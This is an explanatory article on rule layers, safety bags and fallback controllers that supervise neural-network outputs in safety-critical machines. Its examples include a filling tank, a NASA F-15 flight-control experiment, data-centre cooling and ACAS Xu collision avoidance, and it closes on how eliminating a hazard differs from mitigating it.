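# Rule-based supervision of neural-network outputs in safety-critical systems

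## Hazardous outputs and the reasons for a separate rule layer

In rule-based supervision, a layer of explicit rules stands between a neural network and the machine it controls, such as a car, a drug pump or the valves in a chemical plant. The layer checks each output before it takes effect and blocks, limits or replaces any that the rules forbid. Engineers write the rules after a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. The strongest claim for such a layer is that it eliminates hazards, while other measures only mitigate them by making harm less likely or less severe.

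A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as an overfull tank or a car too close to the one ahead. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a hazard that arises daily and at worst dents a bumper may carry less risk than one that arises once in a decade and releases chlorine. A system is safety-critical if its failure can seriously harm people or the environment. Safety engineers do not promise that such a system is free of risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (2023), a survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", a definition taken from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electronics and software.

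Developers of safety-critical systems usually have to convince an assessor with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The evidence comes from tests and from analysis of the design. Analysts can read a conventional program and work out what it will do, but they cannot do this with a neural network. Most of the argument for a separate rule layer starts from this difference.

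### Why tests and weights do not settle the matter

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers. A braking controller, for instance, might take in speed, distance and camera pixels and output a brake pressure. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A whole layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x holds the incoming numbers, W the weights, b the constants and σ the nonlinear function. A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs on many examples with the desired ones, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating. The finished network reproduces the examples well, but the weights also determine its outputs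 for inputs that were not among the examples, and no designer chose those outputs.

Testers cannot in practice try every input, so they take samples and reason statistically. Ten sensors with a thousand distinguishable readings each already allow 10³⁰ combinations, and a camera allows vastly more. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reissues the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 part 7, gives the number of failure-free runs needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 100 demands takes 300 runs. Showing with 99.9% confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 demands takes 690,000. If a component fails with probability p per run, the chance that n runs all succeed is about e^(−pn), so a confidence of C requires n = ln(1/(1 − C))/p runs without a failure, which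 matches both figures.

By this formula, the most critical systems would need an impractical amount of testing. For these systems, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put the target probability of a dangerous failure at around 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or one failure in roughly 114,000 years. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a dangerous failure, which is some 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand. The hours must also come from conditions like those of later use, and retraining changes the function that the hours were evidence for. The survey contrasts this target with the 99% accuracy that is considered excellent for AI in general. At that accuracy, a controller that gives ten outputs a second would give 360 wrong outputs an hour out of 36,000. Accuracy per output and dangerous failures per hour are different quantities,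 and many of the 360 would do no damage, but the gap spans many orders of magnitude.

Inspecting the weights does not close this gap. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), complain that typical networks "scatter their functional behaviour around its weights in incomprehensible fashion". Each weight affects many outputs, and no single weight corresponds to an instruction such as "brake when the gap falls below 20 metres".

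The remaining option is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network has a stated property. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, judge it very attractive because a proof earns a high level of trust, but "not a practical reality" for deep networks with many parameters. Even where a proof succeeds, someone must first specify exactly which outputs must never occur in which states, and that specification is already most of what a rule layer needs.

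### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Industry used neural networks in medicine, process control and defence when Kurd and Kelly, both at the University of York, were writing, but only to give advice, because nobody had made a convincing safety argument for a larger role. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) described the same restriction four years later. Many techniques improved a network's average performance on test data, but Kurd and Kelly objected that a better average did not address hazards, and they set out what a safety case for a network would have to establish.

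Kurd and Kelly's top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. Four goals support it. The network must map inputs to outputs correctly, at least over some part of the desired function. Its behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil what it has already learned. It must tolerate faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified range, though Kurd and Kelly treat this goal as optional because its importance varies with the application. Finally, it must not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of the input. For this last goal they suggest "output monitors or bounds" as one possible solution, which is an early form of the rule layer.

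The weak point is the definition of a hazardous output as "an output outside a specified set or target function", where the target function is the mapping that the designers want the network to learn. This definition measures error rather than danger, so it includes harmless errors and misses outputs that are dangerous even though they meet the specification.

If the target function of a cruise controller specifies 100 km/h and the network settles at 99 on an empty road, the output is wrong but harmless. Now suppose the designers took their target function from skilled drivers on dry roads, so that a car travelling at 80 km/h starts full braking 60 metres before a stationary car. It needs about 36 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but about 250 metres on ice, where the coefficient is 0.1. On ice, a network that reproduces the target function perfectly will drive into the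 stationary car, even though none of its outputs is hazardous by Kurd and Kelly's definition.

A "specified set" works little better as a definition if it stays the same in all conditions. Fully opening an inlet valve is harmless when a tank is one-third full but makes the tank overflow when it is nearly full. A fixed set of allowed valve positions has to permit that output in both states or forbid it in both. Also, if "hazardous" means "departs from the target function", a network that meets the goal of correct mapping automatically meets the goal of creating no hazardous outputs, so the second goal is redundant. However, Kurd and Kelly leave open how to specify the set, and they want hazard analysis to supply constraints on behaviour. Using such an analysis to specify the set for each state would come close to a workable definition.

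A hazardous output can be defined as a network output that would create or worsen a hazard given the system's actual state, whether or not it is the correct response to the network's input. The input may differ from the actual state. For example, if a level sensor sticks at one-third while the tank fills, opening the valve is hazardous even though it is the right response to the reading. An output that commands no action can also be hazardous, such as a brake pressure of zero when braking is needed.

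Under this definition, nobody can tell whether an output is hazardous without knowing the system's state and predicting the output's effect. Engineers therefore use a permitted set, which contains the outputs that the rules allow in a given state. Where the rules are wrong, this set may exclude harmless outputs or include hazardous ones.

### The safety bag

The idea of a separate checker came from railway signalling, where it guarded conventional software. An interlocking is the equipment that sets points and signals at a station and prevents two trains from receiving conflicting routes. In *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, Kantz and Koza (1995) describe ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking from what was by then Alcatel Austria, and say that work on it started in 1985. The first installation began operating in 1989, and about 15 were running by the time they wrote. The designers used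 two channels of deliberately different design to meet the strict safety requirements.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a module meant to guarantee the safety of the ELEKTRA system. The module was a production system, a set of if-then rules that apply whenever their conditions match the current facts. The complete prototype, still under construction, was to hold roughly 100 to 200 safety assertions. One such assertion might forbid a signal to show "proceed" while any points on the route remain unlocked. In 1987 these rules were considered artificial intelligence and supervised ordinary code, whereas in rule-based supervision of neural networks, the artificial intelligence is the component being supervised.

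Engineers came to call such a checker a safety bag. IEC 61508-7, in the edition reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes it as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification from the main computer. It only has to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer is heading for a potentially hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer has to bring the system back to a safe one.

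The bag is feasible because it checks only whether an output is safe, not whether it is correct. Suppose a signaller requests a route to platform 2 and the main computer sets a clear, locked route to platform 3. The bag allows it, because passengers are on the wrong platform but no trains collide. Since the bag does not have to find the right route, it does not need the timetable or the routing logic. A person can review its couple of hundred rules one at a time, which nobody can do with a network's weights. The bag also needs its own specification, because a checker built from the main computer's specification would repeat its mistakes. The same entry requires the bag's hardware and software to meet the appropriate safety integrity level, on IEC 61508's four-step scale of how dependable a safety function must be, so assurance is still required, but for a smaller component.

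The 2010 edition of the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* replaced the 2000 edition, and the safety bag now appears to be listed as a "diverse monitor". The consultancy Risknowlogy, in *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, explains that such a monitor can share a computer with the controller if it has its own memory partition, its own clock and sole authority over the safety output. Researchers have also applied the safety bag, earlier used on railways, to self-driving vehicles. In *Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles*, Brini, Crubille and colleagues (2018) studied one that checks a test vehicle's state against safety rules and then takes or disables actions. They concluded that it can significantly reduce the risks of their experiments.

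### Using an AI safely without proving it safe

The safety bag does not depend on how the main computer chooses its actions, so a neural network can replace the main computer. Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, build on this to argue for asking whether the system uses the AI safely, which it can do even if the AI remains a black box. They observe that much research instead tries to make the AI itself safe. This requires either methods simple enough to analyse or tight control over what the AI may learn, and both sacrifice some of the capability that made the AI worth using.

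Winther and Fredriksen's main example is a car. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can run on AI without becoming safety-critical, because a separate collision-avoidance function, which can use radar or lidar and simple rules, handles the danger. If the AI behaves oddly, collision avoidance steps in more often than it should. This is a reliability problem, which requires far less rigorous proof than a safety problem. For lane-keeping without AI, they propose a cable under the road surface that emits a signal for the car to follow, but few roads have one. They call the example simplified and accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option in autonomous driving.

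Two designs follow. In the first, the plant already has an independent safety function, as a nuclear power station has its reactor trip system. Engineers add the AI, keep the old controller, and install a monitor that determines in every control cycle which of the two drives the process. For safety they then need to show only that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. In the second design there is no independent safety function, and the old controller, now the fallback controller, has to keep the system safe. Here Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that the developer must substantiate:

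1. The monitor detects that the system has left defined bounds and hands control to the fallback controller before the system reaches an unsafe state.
2. The fallback controller, once in control, can avoid an unsafe state.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the fallback controller to fail in that task.

None of the three claims requires the AI's outputs to be correct. The AI could even keep learning during operation, which would probably invalidate a safety case based on its own behaviour. But because nothing is assumed about the AI, the first two claims must hold for every state into which it could steer the system, including states that the old controller never met in its years of service. Winther and Fredriksen say that the viability of the second design depends on how fast the process can change state, and they prefer the first design wherever an independent safety function exists.

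The loss of performance depends on what the monitor checks. A monitor that checks outputs discards any it cannot recognise as acceptable, even one "smarter" than anything a conventional algorithm would have produced. For example, a car's network might find a safe gap in traffic, but the rule layer would make the car brake if its rules could not identify the gap as safe. This is a false intervention, meaning that the layer steps in although the network's output was safe. Kurd and Kelly warned of the same loss in 2003, noting that constraints imposed to support a safety argument could over-constrain a network's performance.

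Winther and Fredriksen's designs monitor the state of the system and intervene at the last possible moment, which leaves the AI more freedom. The drawback they name for the first design is the work of developing the monitor and documenting that the parts are independent. Monitoring the state weakens the objection to output checks but doesn't remove it, since a bound on the state also excludes good strategies that run close to the limit. It also works only where the process changes slowly enough for someone to observe the effect of an output and still correct it. This is often true of a chemical tank but may not be true of a car at motorway speed. Where it isn't, the rules have to check the output before it takes effect, even if they reject some good outputs.

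## How rules block, limit or replace a network's output

In each cycle of a digital controller, sensors supply an estimate x of the system's state, such as the level in a tank, or a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The network N computes an output u = N(x). The rule layer then determines S(x), the set of outputs permitted in that state, and checks whether u is in it. If it is, the layer passes u unchanged to the valve, brake or control surface. If it isn't, the layer must send a different command, because the machine needs one in every cycle.

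### Four forms of intervention

Take a tank that holds 100 litres, where the hazard is overfilling. Once a second, a network sets the inflow to between 0 and 10 litres a second, and normally nothing flows out. The engineers keep a safety margin of 5 litres, which is the distance between the rule's threshold and the point at which the hazard begins. The rules therefore forbid any output that would take the level above 95 litres. One second of inflow u raises the level from v to v + u, so for levels up to 95 litres the permitted set is

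S(v) = { u : 0 ≤ u ≤ min(10, 95 − v) }

and above 95 litres it contains only zero. Up to 85 litres the rule never interferes, since even full inflow keeps the level within the threshold. At 92 litres it permits at most 3 litres a second. Suppose that the network's output at this point is 6.

A veto blocks the network's output but doesn't specify what the valve should do next. If the valve keeps a previous setting of 5 litres a second, the level rises to 97 litres and the veto has almost no effect. Designers therefore pair a veto with a default command, which for the tank would be to close the valve.

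A limit replaces the output with the nearest value in the permitted set, the w in S(x) that minimises |w − u|. For the tank this is 3 litres a second. Limits suit quantities such as flow or brake pressure, where a little less of the same action is usually still sensible. They suit steering less well, because a car that can pass an obstacle on either side has permitted steering angles to the left and right with a gap between them. A small change in the network's output can then make the nearest permitted angle jump from one side to the other. A choice among named actions, such as "turn left" and "climb", has no nearest value.

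An override replaces the network's output with an action specified in the rule. The action may involve equipment that the network does not control. For example, a rule for the tank might close the inlet and also open a drain that passes 4 litres a second.

In a handover, a fallback controller takes over from the network for more than one cycle. A simple fallback for the tank could aim for 94 litres and add half the remaining shortfall each second, which gives an inflow of 1 litre a second at a level of 92 litres. It keeps control until a return condition is met, such as the network's outputs staying within the permitted set for a full minute. Without such a condition, control could switch back and forth every second.

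| Intervention at 92 litres | Command to the tank | Level after one second | Next command comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inflow 6 | 98 litres | Network |
| Veto with closed valve | Inflow 0 | 92 litres | Network, up to 3 permitted |
| Limit | Inflow 3 | 95 litres | Network, only 0 permitted |
| Override | Inflow 0, drain 4 | 88 litres | Network, up to 7 permitted |
| Handover | Inflow 1 | 93 litres | Fallback controller |

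If the level reading is right and the valve can close in the next cycle, an inflow of 6 does not overflow the tank, and all four interventions are false. The margin guards against a wrong reading. If the tank holds 96 litres while the sensor shows 92, an inflow of 6 overfills it, but an inflow of 3 takes it only to 99. With a 5-litre margin, the limit prevents an overflow as long as the sensor reads no more than 5 litres too low.

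### Override rules and their conflicts

Programmers often write such rules as scattered pieces of code. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, gives the example of DeepRM, a network that assigns computing resources to waiting jobs. It sometimes selected a nonexistent job, so its developers added a few lines of Python that changed any such choice to "pass". Katz objects that as such fixes accumulate, it becomes unclear which takes precedence and how they interact.

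Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q is a condition on its outputs, and α is an action. When P and Q both hold, the system carries out α, whatever the network chose. In his example, a small network takes inputs x₁ and x₂, scores two actions, y₁ and y₂, and selects the one with the higher score. For the inputs (1, 0) the scores are 1 and 0, so the network selects y₁. The rule ⟨x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, true, y₂⟩ changes the selection to y₂. Because Q is "true" here, whether the rule applies depends only on the inputs. If Q were "y₂ scores above 10", the rule would not apply and the selection would remain y₁.

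One rule for the tank could be ⟨91 < v ≤ 92, u > 3, close the inlet⟩. Because P refers only to inputs and Q only to outputs, a bound that varies with the level requires a series of these triples, one for each band of levels. Each rule has to be strict enough for the top of its band, so at 91.2 litres this one would reject an inflow of 3.5 that the formula for S(v) permits. Narrower bands reject fewer permitted inflows but require more rules.

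Two triples conflict when the conditions of both hold and their actions differ, because the definition then requires two incompatible actions. Rules that only narrow the permitted set can also conflict. For example, if the water entering the tank also cools a pump, a second rule might require an inflow of at least 4 litres a second while the pump runs. When the tank holds 92 litres, the overfilling rule permits 0 to 3 litres a second and the cooling rule permits 4 to 10, so no inflow satisfies both.

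To give such cases a defined meaning, Katz treats every rule as a separate "scenario" that may block outputs but may not request them. Only the network requests outputs. The system carries out the highest-scoring output that no rule blocks, so a rule can still force a particular action by blocking all the others. The order in which programmers wrote the rules no longer matters, because the system combines all the blocks before it selects an output.

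Rules can block every available output. Katz gives the tiny network a second rule that blocks y₂ once after three selections in a row, so that the network tries something else. If the inputs (2, 1) keep arriving, the first rule blocks y₁ every time and the system selects y₂. After three rounds, the second rule blocks y₂ as well, and the system is deadlocked. In Katz's model, the program then stops. A physical plant can't stop in the same way, because the valve stays in some position and the water keeps running.

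Katz's remedy is to verify the rules automatically each time someone adds one. If a sequence of inputs leads to a deadlock, the tool returns it so that the modeller can repair the rules. His version of the DeepRM rule can't cause a deadlock by itself, because it never blocks "pass". The same precaution works for a machine if one action is safe in every state and no rule may block it. If no such action exists, the engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and so which hazard to accept. For the tank, they might give the overfilling rule priority and have it stop the pump too.

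Katz does not think a growing set of rules could eventually make the network unnecessary, because rules usually forbid some behaviour and leave the network to rank what remains. His two test systems, the job scheduler and a controller for congestion in computer networks, show that programmers can write real rules in this form. Errors in either system would reduce throughput but not injure anyone, so these tests provide little evidence about safety.

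### Checking the output or watching the state

The tank rule predicts where an output would lead and can block it before it takes effect. The state monitor in the designs of Winther and Fredriksen does not check the output, so it has to allow for the worst output the AI could give.

In the tank example, the worst output adds 10 litres in a one-second cycle. To keep the level from passing 95 litres, a state monitor must take control from the network as soon as the level exceeds 85. At 92 litres, the monitor would already have taken over, whereas the output check would still let the network fill the tank at 3 litres a second. A shorter cycle narrows this difference. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, the worst output would add 1 litre, and the monitor could leave the network in control until the level reached 94.

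Checking the output has a different weakness because it relies on a prediction. The prediction v + u is wrong if rain runs into the tank or the valve lets through more than its setting. A state monitor detects the rise in level whatever the cause, as long as the level sensor works. The two checks therefore fail in different circumstances, and a design can use both.

Control engineers call the combination of a state monitor and a fallback controller the Simplex architecture. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller drives the machine as long as the machine is in a state from which the simpler one can still keep it safe. Winther and Fredriksen's second design, in which the old controller has to keep the system safe, has this structure, and a Simplex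 system requires evidence for the same three claims.

Run-time assurance is a broader term, common in aviation, that also covers designs that correct individual outputs. Winther and Fredriksen cite a 2021 ASTM International standard practice that describes such architectures for aircraft functions too complex to assure at the design stage. Checks during operation then replace some of the evidence that would otherwise have to come from development.

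### Learned monitors and constraints inside the network

A rule layer is one of several ways to guard against a network's errors. In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) distinguish this kind of separate supervision from hardening, which means making the network itself dependable enough for a safety-critical task. The two approaches can complement each other, but the paper covers only hardening and excludes systems with a separate safety channel. Adler and colleagues selected 43 of 885 papers and identified 54 hardening methods in them.

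Constraints built into the network are a form of hardening. Designers can cap the weights, for example, or add a final layer that keeps every output within a fixed range. Such a layer can guarantee that the inflow never exceeds 10 litres a second, but a fixed range can't change with how full the tank is. Designers could make the limit vary by programming the whole formula for S(v) into the final layer, but the rule would then run in the same program as the network, and a single fault could disable both.

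A learned monitor is a second trained model that estimates whether the first model's output is reliable, for instance by measuring how far the current input differs from the training examples. It can react to situations that no written rule covers. But its criteria are also encoded in weights, so engineers cannot review them one by one as they can written rules, and must again rely on statistical tests.

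A monitoring system may combine several kinds of check. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems on behalf of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their safety monitor has an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, along with recovery actions. Rules on a network's outputs would come under the behaviour guard.

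### A limiter on a neural flight controller

NASA tested a rule layer over neural networks that kept learning in flight on a heavily modified F-15. The aim was to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. A conventional controller calculated how far to move the control surfaces, and neural networks for roll, pitch and yaw added corrections to its commands. The networks adjusted their weights as long as the aircraft's response differed from the desired one. They ran on a single processor without a backup, while the conventional control laws and the safety monitors ran on the aircraft's four-way redundant flight computers.

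*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the fault that worried the engineers most, a "hardover", in which the network would command a control surface to move rapidly and stay there. This could overload the airframe. The pilot required that any disengagement of the network cause no more than 2 g of vertical and 0.5 g of sideways acceleration from steady flight.

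The first safeguard compared the aircraft's angle of attack, bank angle, rates of rotation, accelerations, speed, altitude and other quantities with a table of limits. The narrower of two tables allowed a vertical acceleration between −1 and 2.1 g, for instance, and the wider one between −2 and 5 g. If any value left its range, the flight computers stopped using the network and went back to the conventional control laws.

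This safeguard failed when the engineers simulated hardovers before flight. In the pitch test, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In the roll test, the monitor never reacted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, even though Larson and colleagues considered the aircraft's response unacceptable.

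The engineers therefore added a check on the networks' outputs, called the "floating limiter". For each network, it sets a window with upper and lower bounds. The window follows the network's command, but much more slowly than the command can change. Inside the window, the command can move at full speed. If it keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter lets it move only as fast as the window. At the same moment, a counter starts and the network receives a signal to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the flight computers switch to the conventional control laws.

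With the floating limiter, the acceleration in the same pitch test peaked at about 2.3 g. The engineers also simulated hardovers at half-second intervals throughout demanding manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. They did not fly conditions in which the load on any part of the airframe exceeded 80% of its design limit unless further analysis cleared those conditions. In one simulated case, the limiter reduced the acceleration from a hardover to about 2.5 g, from 11 g and more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage without it.

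The limiter involved compromises. Pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window moved. In some simulations with severe failures, the limiter disengaged the network within a few time steps, although nothing was wrong with the network. Because the limiter contains no model of what a command will do to the aircraft, it can't separate helpful corrections from harmful ones. It only bounds how far a command can run in one direction before the conventional laws take over.

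The flights gave mixed results. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report on two pilots who flew in formation while the control system simulated a failure by holding the left stabilator, one half of the movable tailplane, in a fixed position. The pilots rated the aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. The undamaged aircraft scored 2 or 3. With the simulated failure and the networks off, most ratings were between 2 and 4. With the networks on, pitch control generally improved, but one pilot rated lateral control at 7 in two of his three tests, because his corrections and the aircraft's reactions began to reinforce each other in a rolling oscillation.

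A constraint inside the network had contributed to the oscillation. To stop the networks from reacting to trivial errors, the designers had given them "dead zones", error thresholds below which they did not learn. The rolling errors stayed below the threshold, so the roll network never made the adjustment that, according to Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's analysis, would have restored a normal response. The limiter does not appear to have cut the oscillation short either, since Bosworth states in *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides on the project, that very aggressive pilot inputs caused the only safety disengagements. This also means that no real hardover tested the limiter in flight, and the evidence that it offers protection comes from simulation. At the time of the slides, the team was improving the network and planned to use an F/A-18 for future research on adaptive control.

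### Operators' limits on data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling of several data centres, after an earlier version had only advised the operators. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the cloud-based system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system selects the combination that uses the least energy while meeting safety constraints that the operators have defined. It sends this combination to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

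The constraints apply twice. In the cloud they restrict the search for a good action, and at the data centre a separate system tests the resulting action. Only the second check is a rule layer between the network and the machine. It still works if the cloud software has a fault or a command changes on the way. The AI also applies a learned filter by calculating its confidence in each possible action and discarding those with low confidence.

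If the AI violates a constraint despite these checks, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the conventional rules that ran it before. The designers smoothed the transfer so that it would not cause a sudden change. They also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, accepting smaller savings as a result.

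Gamble and Gao put the average saving at around 30%, up from 12% when autonomous control began. These are the companies' own figures. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives about 40% for the earlier advisory version, but the two figures may rest on different comparisons, so they do not show how much the constraints reduced the saving. There is less evidence about the design's safety. Gamble and Gao say the system operates safely but do not report how often the local check rejected an action or whether any rejected action would have caused harm. Conditions were also favourable, with minutes between decisions and a proven fallback on site. In 2018 Google planned to widen the AI's operating range as the technology matured. Neither account covers what happened afterwards.

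### A network that falls back on its original tables

For collision avoidance, researchers have proposed a rule layer that does not check the network's output during operation. ACAS Xu is a system for uncrewed aircraft that gives one of five advisories when another aircraft comes near: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. It takes them from large precomputed tables that list a score for each advisory in each situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, say that the system would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight-management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can reproduce the tables in far less space, but not perfectly, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

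In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) tried to compress the tables without losing safety. They divided the space of possible situations into small boxes with edges at the values the tables use. Verification software then determined which advisories the network could give anywhere in each box. The network passed for a box if the tables also give all of those advisories for that box. Where the tables give two advisories for a box, the network may therefore give either.

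A fast verification tool, DeepPoly, first confirmed the easy boxes. It overestimates the range of the network's possible outputs, so it can confirm that a box is correct but otherwise leaves it undecided. Two slower tools then examined the undecided boxes, which took two to three days. For every box that still failed, the designers kept the original table entries, which they called the safety net. In flight, a module checks whether the current situation lies in one of these stored boxes. If it does, the advisory comes from the table. Otherwise, it comes from the network.

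In Katz's notation, each stored box corresponds to a rule ⟨the situation lies in this box, true, the table's advisory⟩. The condition on the output is always "true" because the designers compared the network with the tables before flight. They could do this only because the tables give the right answer for every situation. A network that drives a car has no such table, since with one the network would be needed only to save memory.

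According to Christensen and colleagues, the 2021 study covered horizontal manoeuvres with both aircraft at fixed speeds, which left 304,000 boxes. The two best networks agreed with the tables in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The safety net took up less than 0.2 megabytes, compared with 122 to 218 megabytes for the networks. Within this scope, the hybrid gives only advisories that the tables allow. Whether those advisories prevent a collision depends on the tables and on correct information about the other aircraft, and the comparison did not cover either.

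The proposal has stayed in research. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applied structured safety arguments to ACAS Xu in preparation for a future aviation standard, and Pagetti (2023) still listed the hybrid architecture among her group's research topics. Christensen and colleagues found that the 2021 team had not disclosed the details needed to reproduce its results, so they built an open version for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Their best networks represented at least 97% of the data correctly, and a table covered the remaining errors. Together, the network and this table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal avoidance and more than ten times smaller for vertical avoidance. However, Christensen and colleagues compared the network with the original table at every grid point, whereas the 2021 study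 verified whole regions. Aircraft are usually between grid points, so the newer guarantee also depends on how the system handles those positions.

Another group has questioned whether this application needs a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes how to compress the tables without loss by storing them as graphs of yes-or-no decisions. It reports much lower memory use and fast, predictable execution on small onboard computers. If these results hold up, the exact tables will fit on such computers, and no safety net will be needed to catch network errors.

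## What it means to eliminate a hazard rather than reduce its risk

Safety engineers distinguish eliminating a hazard, which means changing the system so that the hazard can no longer arise, from mitigating it, which only reduces the risk. Similarly, replacing the ACAS Xu network with the exact tables would remove network errors, whereas a safety net only catches them.

### Three claims, tested on a tank

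Someone who says that a rule layer "eliminates the hazard" may mean any of three things:

- **The table claim:** no output that the rule table forbids reaches the machine.
- **The output claim:** no hazardous output reaches the machine.
- **The hazard claim:** the hazard can no longer arise.

Suppose the 100-litre tank from the previous section holds a corrosive liquid and stands in a workshop, where an overflow could burn someone. The engineers could protect the workers in several ways.

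The designers could keep the rule that limits the inflow so that the level in the 100-litre tank stays at or below 95 litres. If the sensor shows 90 litres when the tank holds 98, the rule permits an inflow of 5 litres a second. If the network commands that rate, 3 litres overflow within a second. The layer blocked everything that its table forbids for a reading of 90 litres, so the table claim is true, but the output claim is false because the layer allowed a command that made the tank overflow. With an accurate sensor the output claim would hold, but the hazard would remain. If the valve jams fully open at 60 litres, the tank is full four seconds later, even if the network and the layer both command the valve to close.

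Alternatively, the engineers could use pipe sizes to prevent overfilling. They could install an overflow drain at the 95-litre mark that carries 12 litres a second into a holding tank, and an inlet valve that passes at most 10 litres a second when fully open. Once the drain is running full, the tank loses at least 2 litres a second whatever the network commands. No output can overfill the tank, so the output claim holds without any rule, and a jammed valve can't overfill it either. The hazard claim holds as long as the drain stays clear, the supply pressure stays within its design value and the holding tank has room.

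Finally, they could replace the corrosive liquid with water and put the tank over a floor drain. The network could still overfill the tank, even every day, but the overfull tank would no longer be a hazard because it couldn't cause burns. The engineers would still have to check for other kinds of harm, such as water reaching electrical equipment.

| Version of the tank | Table claim | Output claim | Hazard claim |
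|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that limits inflow | True if the layer works | True only if the readings and rules are also right | False |
| Valve that passes less than the drain | No table needed | True while the drain works | True while the drain works |
| Harmless contents | No table needed | True, since no inflow is hazardous | True |

The hazard claim implies the output claim, because an output cannot create or worsen a hazard that cannot arise. The reverse does not hold, because an overflow can have causes other than the network's output.

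In some software, the table claim and the output claim are nearly the same. Katz's rule for the job scheduler forbids selecting a nonexistent job, and the program can determine exactly which jobs exist without a sensor. The two claims are seldom this close in physical systems. For the hybrid version of ACAS Xu, for example, the designers established only a table claim, because they took the tables and the data on the other aircraft as given.

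### Where a rule layer ranks

Safety standards rank protective measures, and elimination comes first. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, contains an "order of precedence" with five steps, listed from most to least effective. The tank examples are added here:

1. Select a design or material without the hazard, such as a harmless liquid.
2. Alter the design to make harm less likely or less severe, for instance by diluting the liquid.
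3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an automatic shut-off.
4. Add warning devices, such as a level alarm.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as gloves.

The department says engineered features actively interrupt the sequence of events that leads to an accident. A rule layer does this between the network's output and the valve's movement, so it belongs with the automatic shut-off, two steps below elimination. The standard allows designers to move down the list only where the better measures are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

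The same standard grades the likelihood of an accident from A, "frequent", to E, "improbable", with a separate level F for "eliminated". Level E is generally for probabilities below one in a million. Level F is for accidents that cannot happen because the hazard is no longer present. According to the department, no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard to level F. The department does not expressly say the same of engineered features, but under the order of precedence they only reduce severity or probability. Adding a rule layer to a tank of corrosive liquid does not remove the liquid.

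The standard classes a hazard that could kill someone as catastrophic. If such a hazard is "probable", its risk is high. A very good rule layer might make it "improbable", which would lower the risk to medium. An authorised official must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and must do so again if experience in service shows that the risk has changed. As software that mitigates a catastrophic hazard, the layer also becomes a "safety-critical item". If the designers eliminate the hazard instead, there is no remaining risk from it to accept and no layer to maintain.

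The department uses "mitigation measure" both for actions that eliminate a hazard and for those that only reduce its risk. This can mislead readers, because a safety report that follows this usage may list a hazard as "mitigated" whether the hazard is gone or a rule layer has only made an accident less likely.

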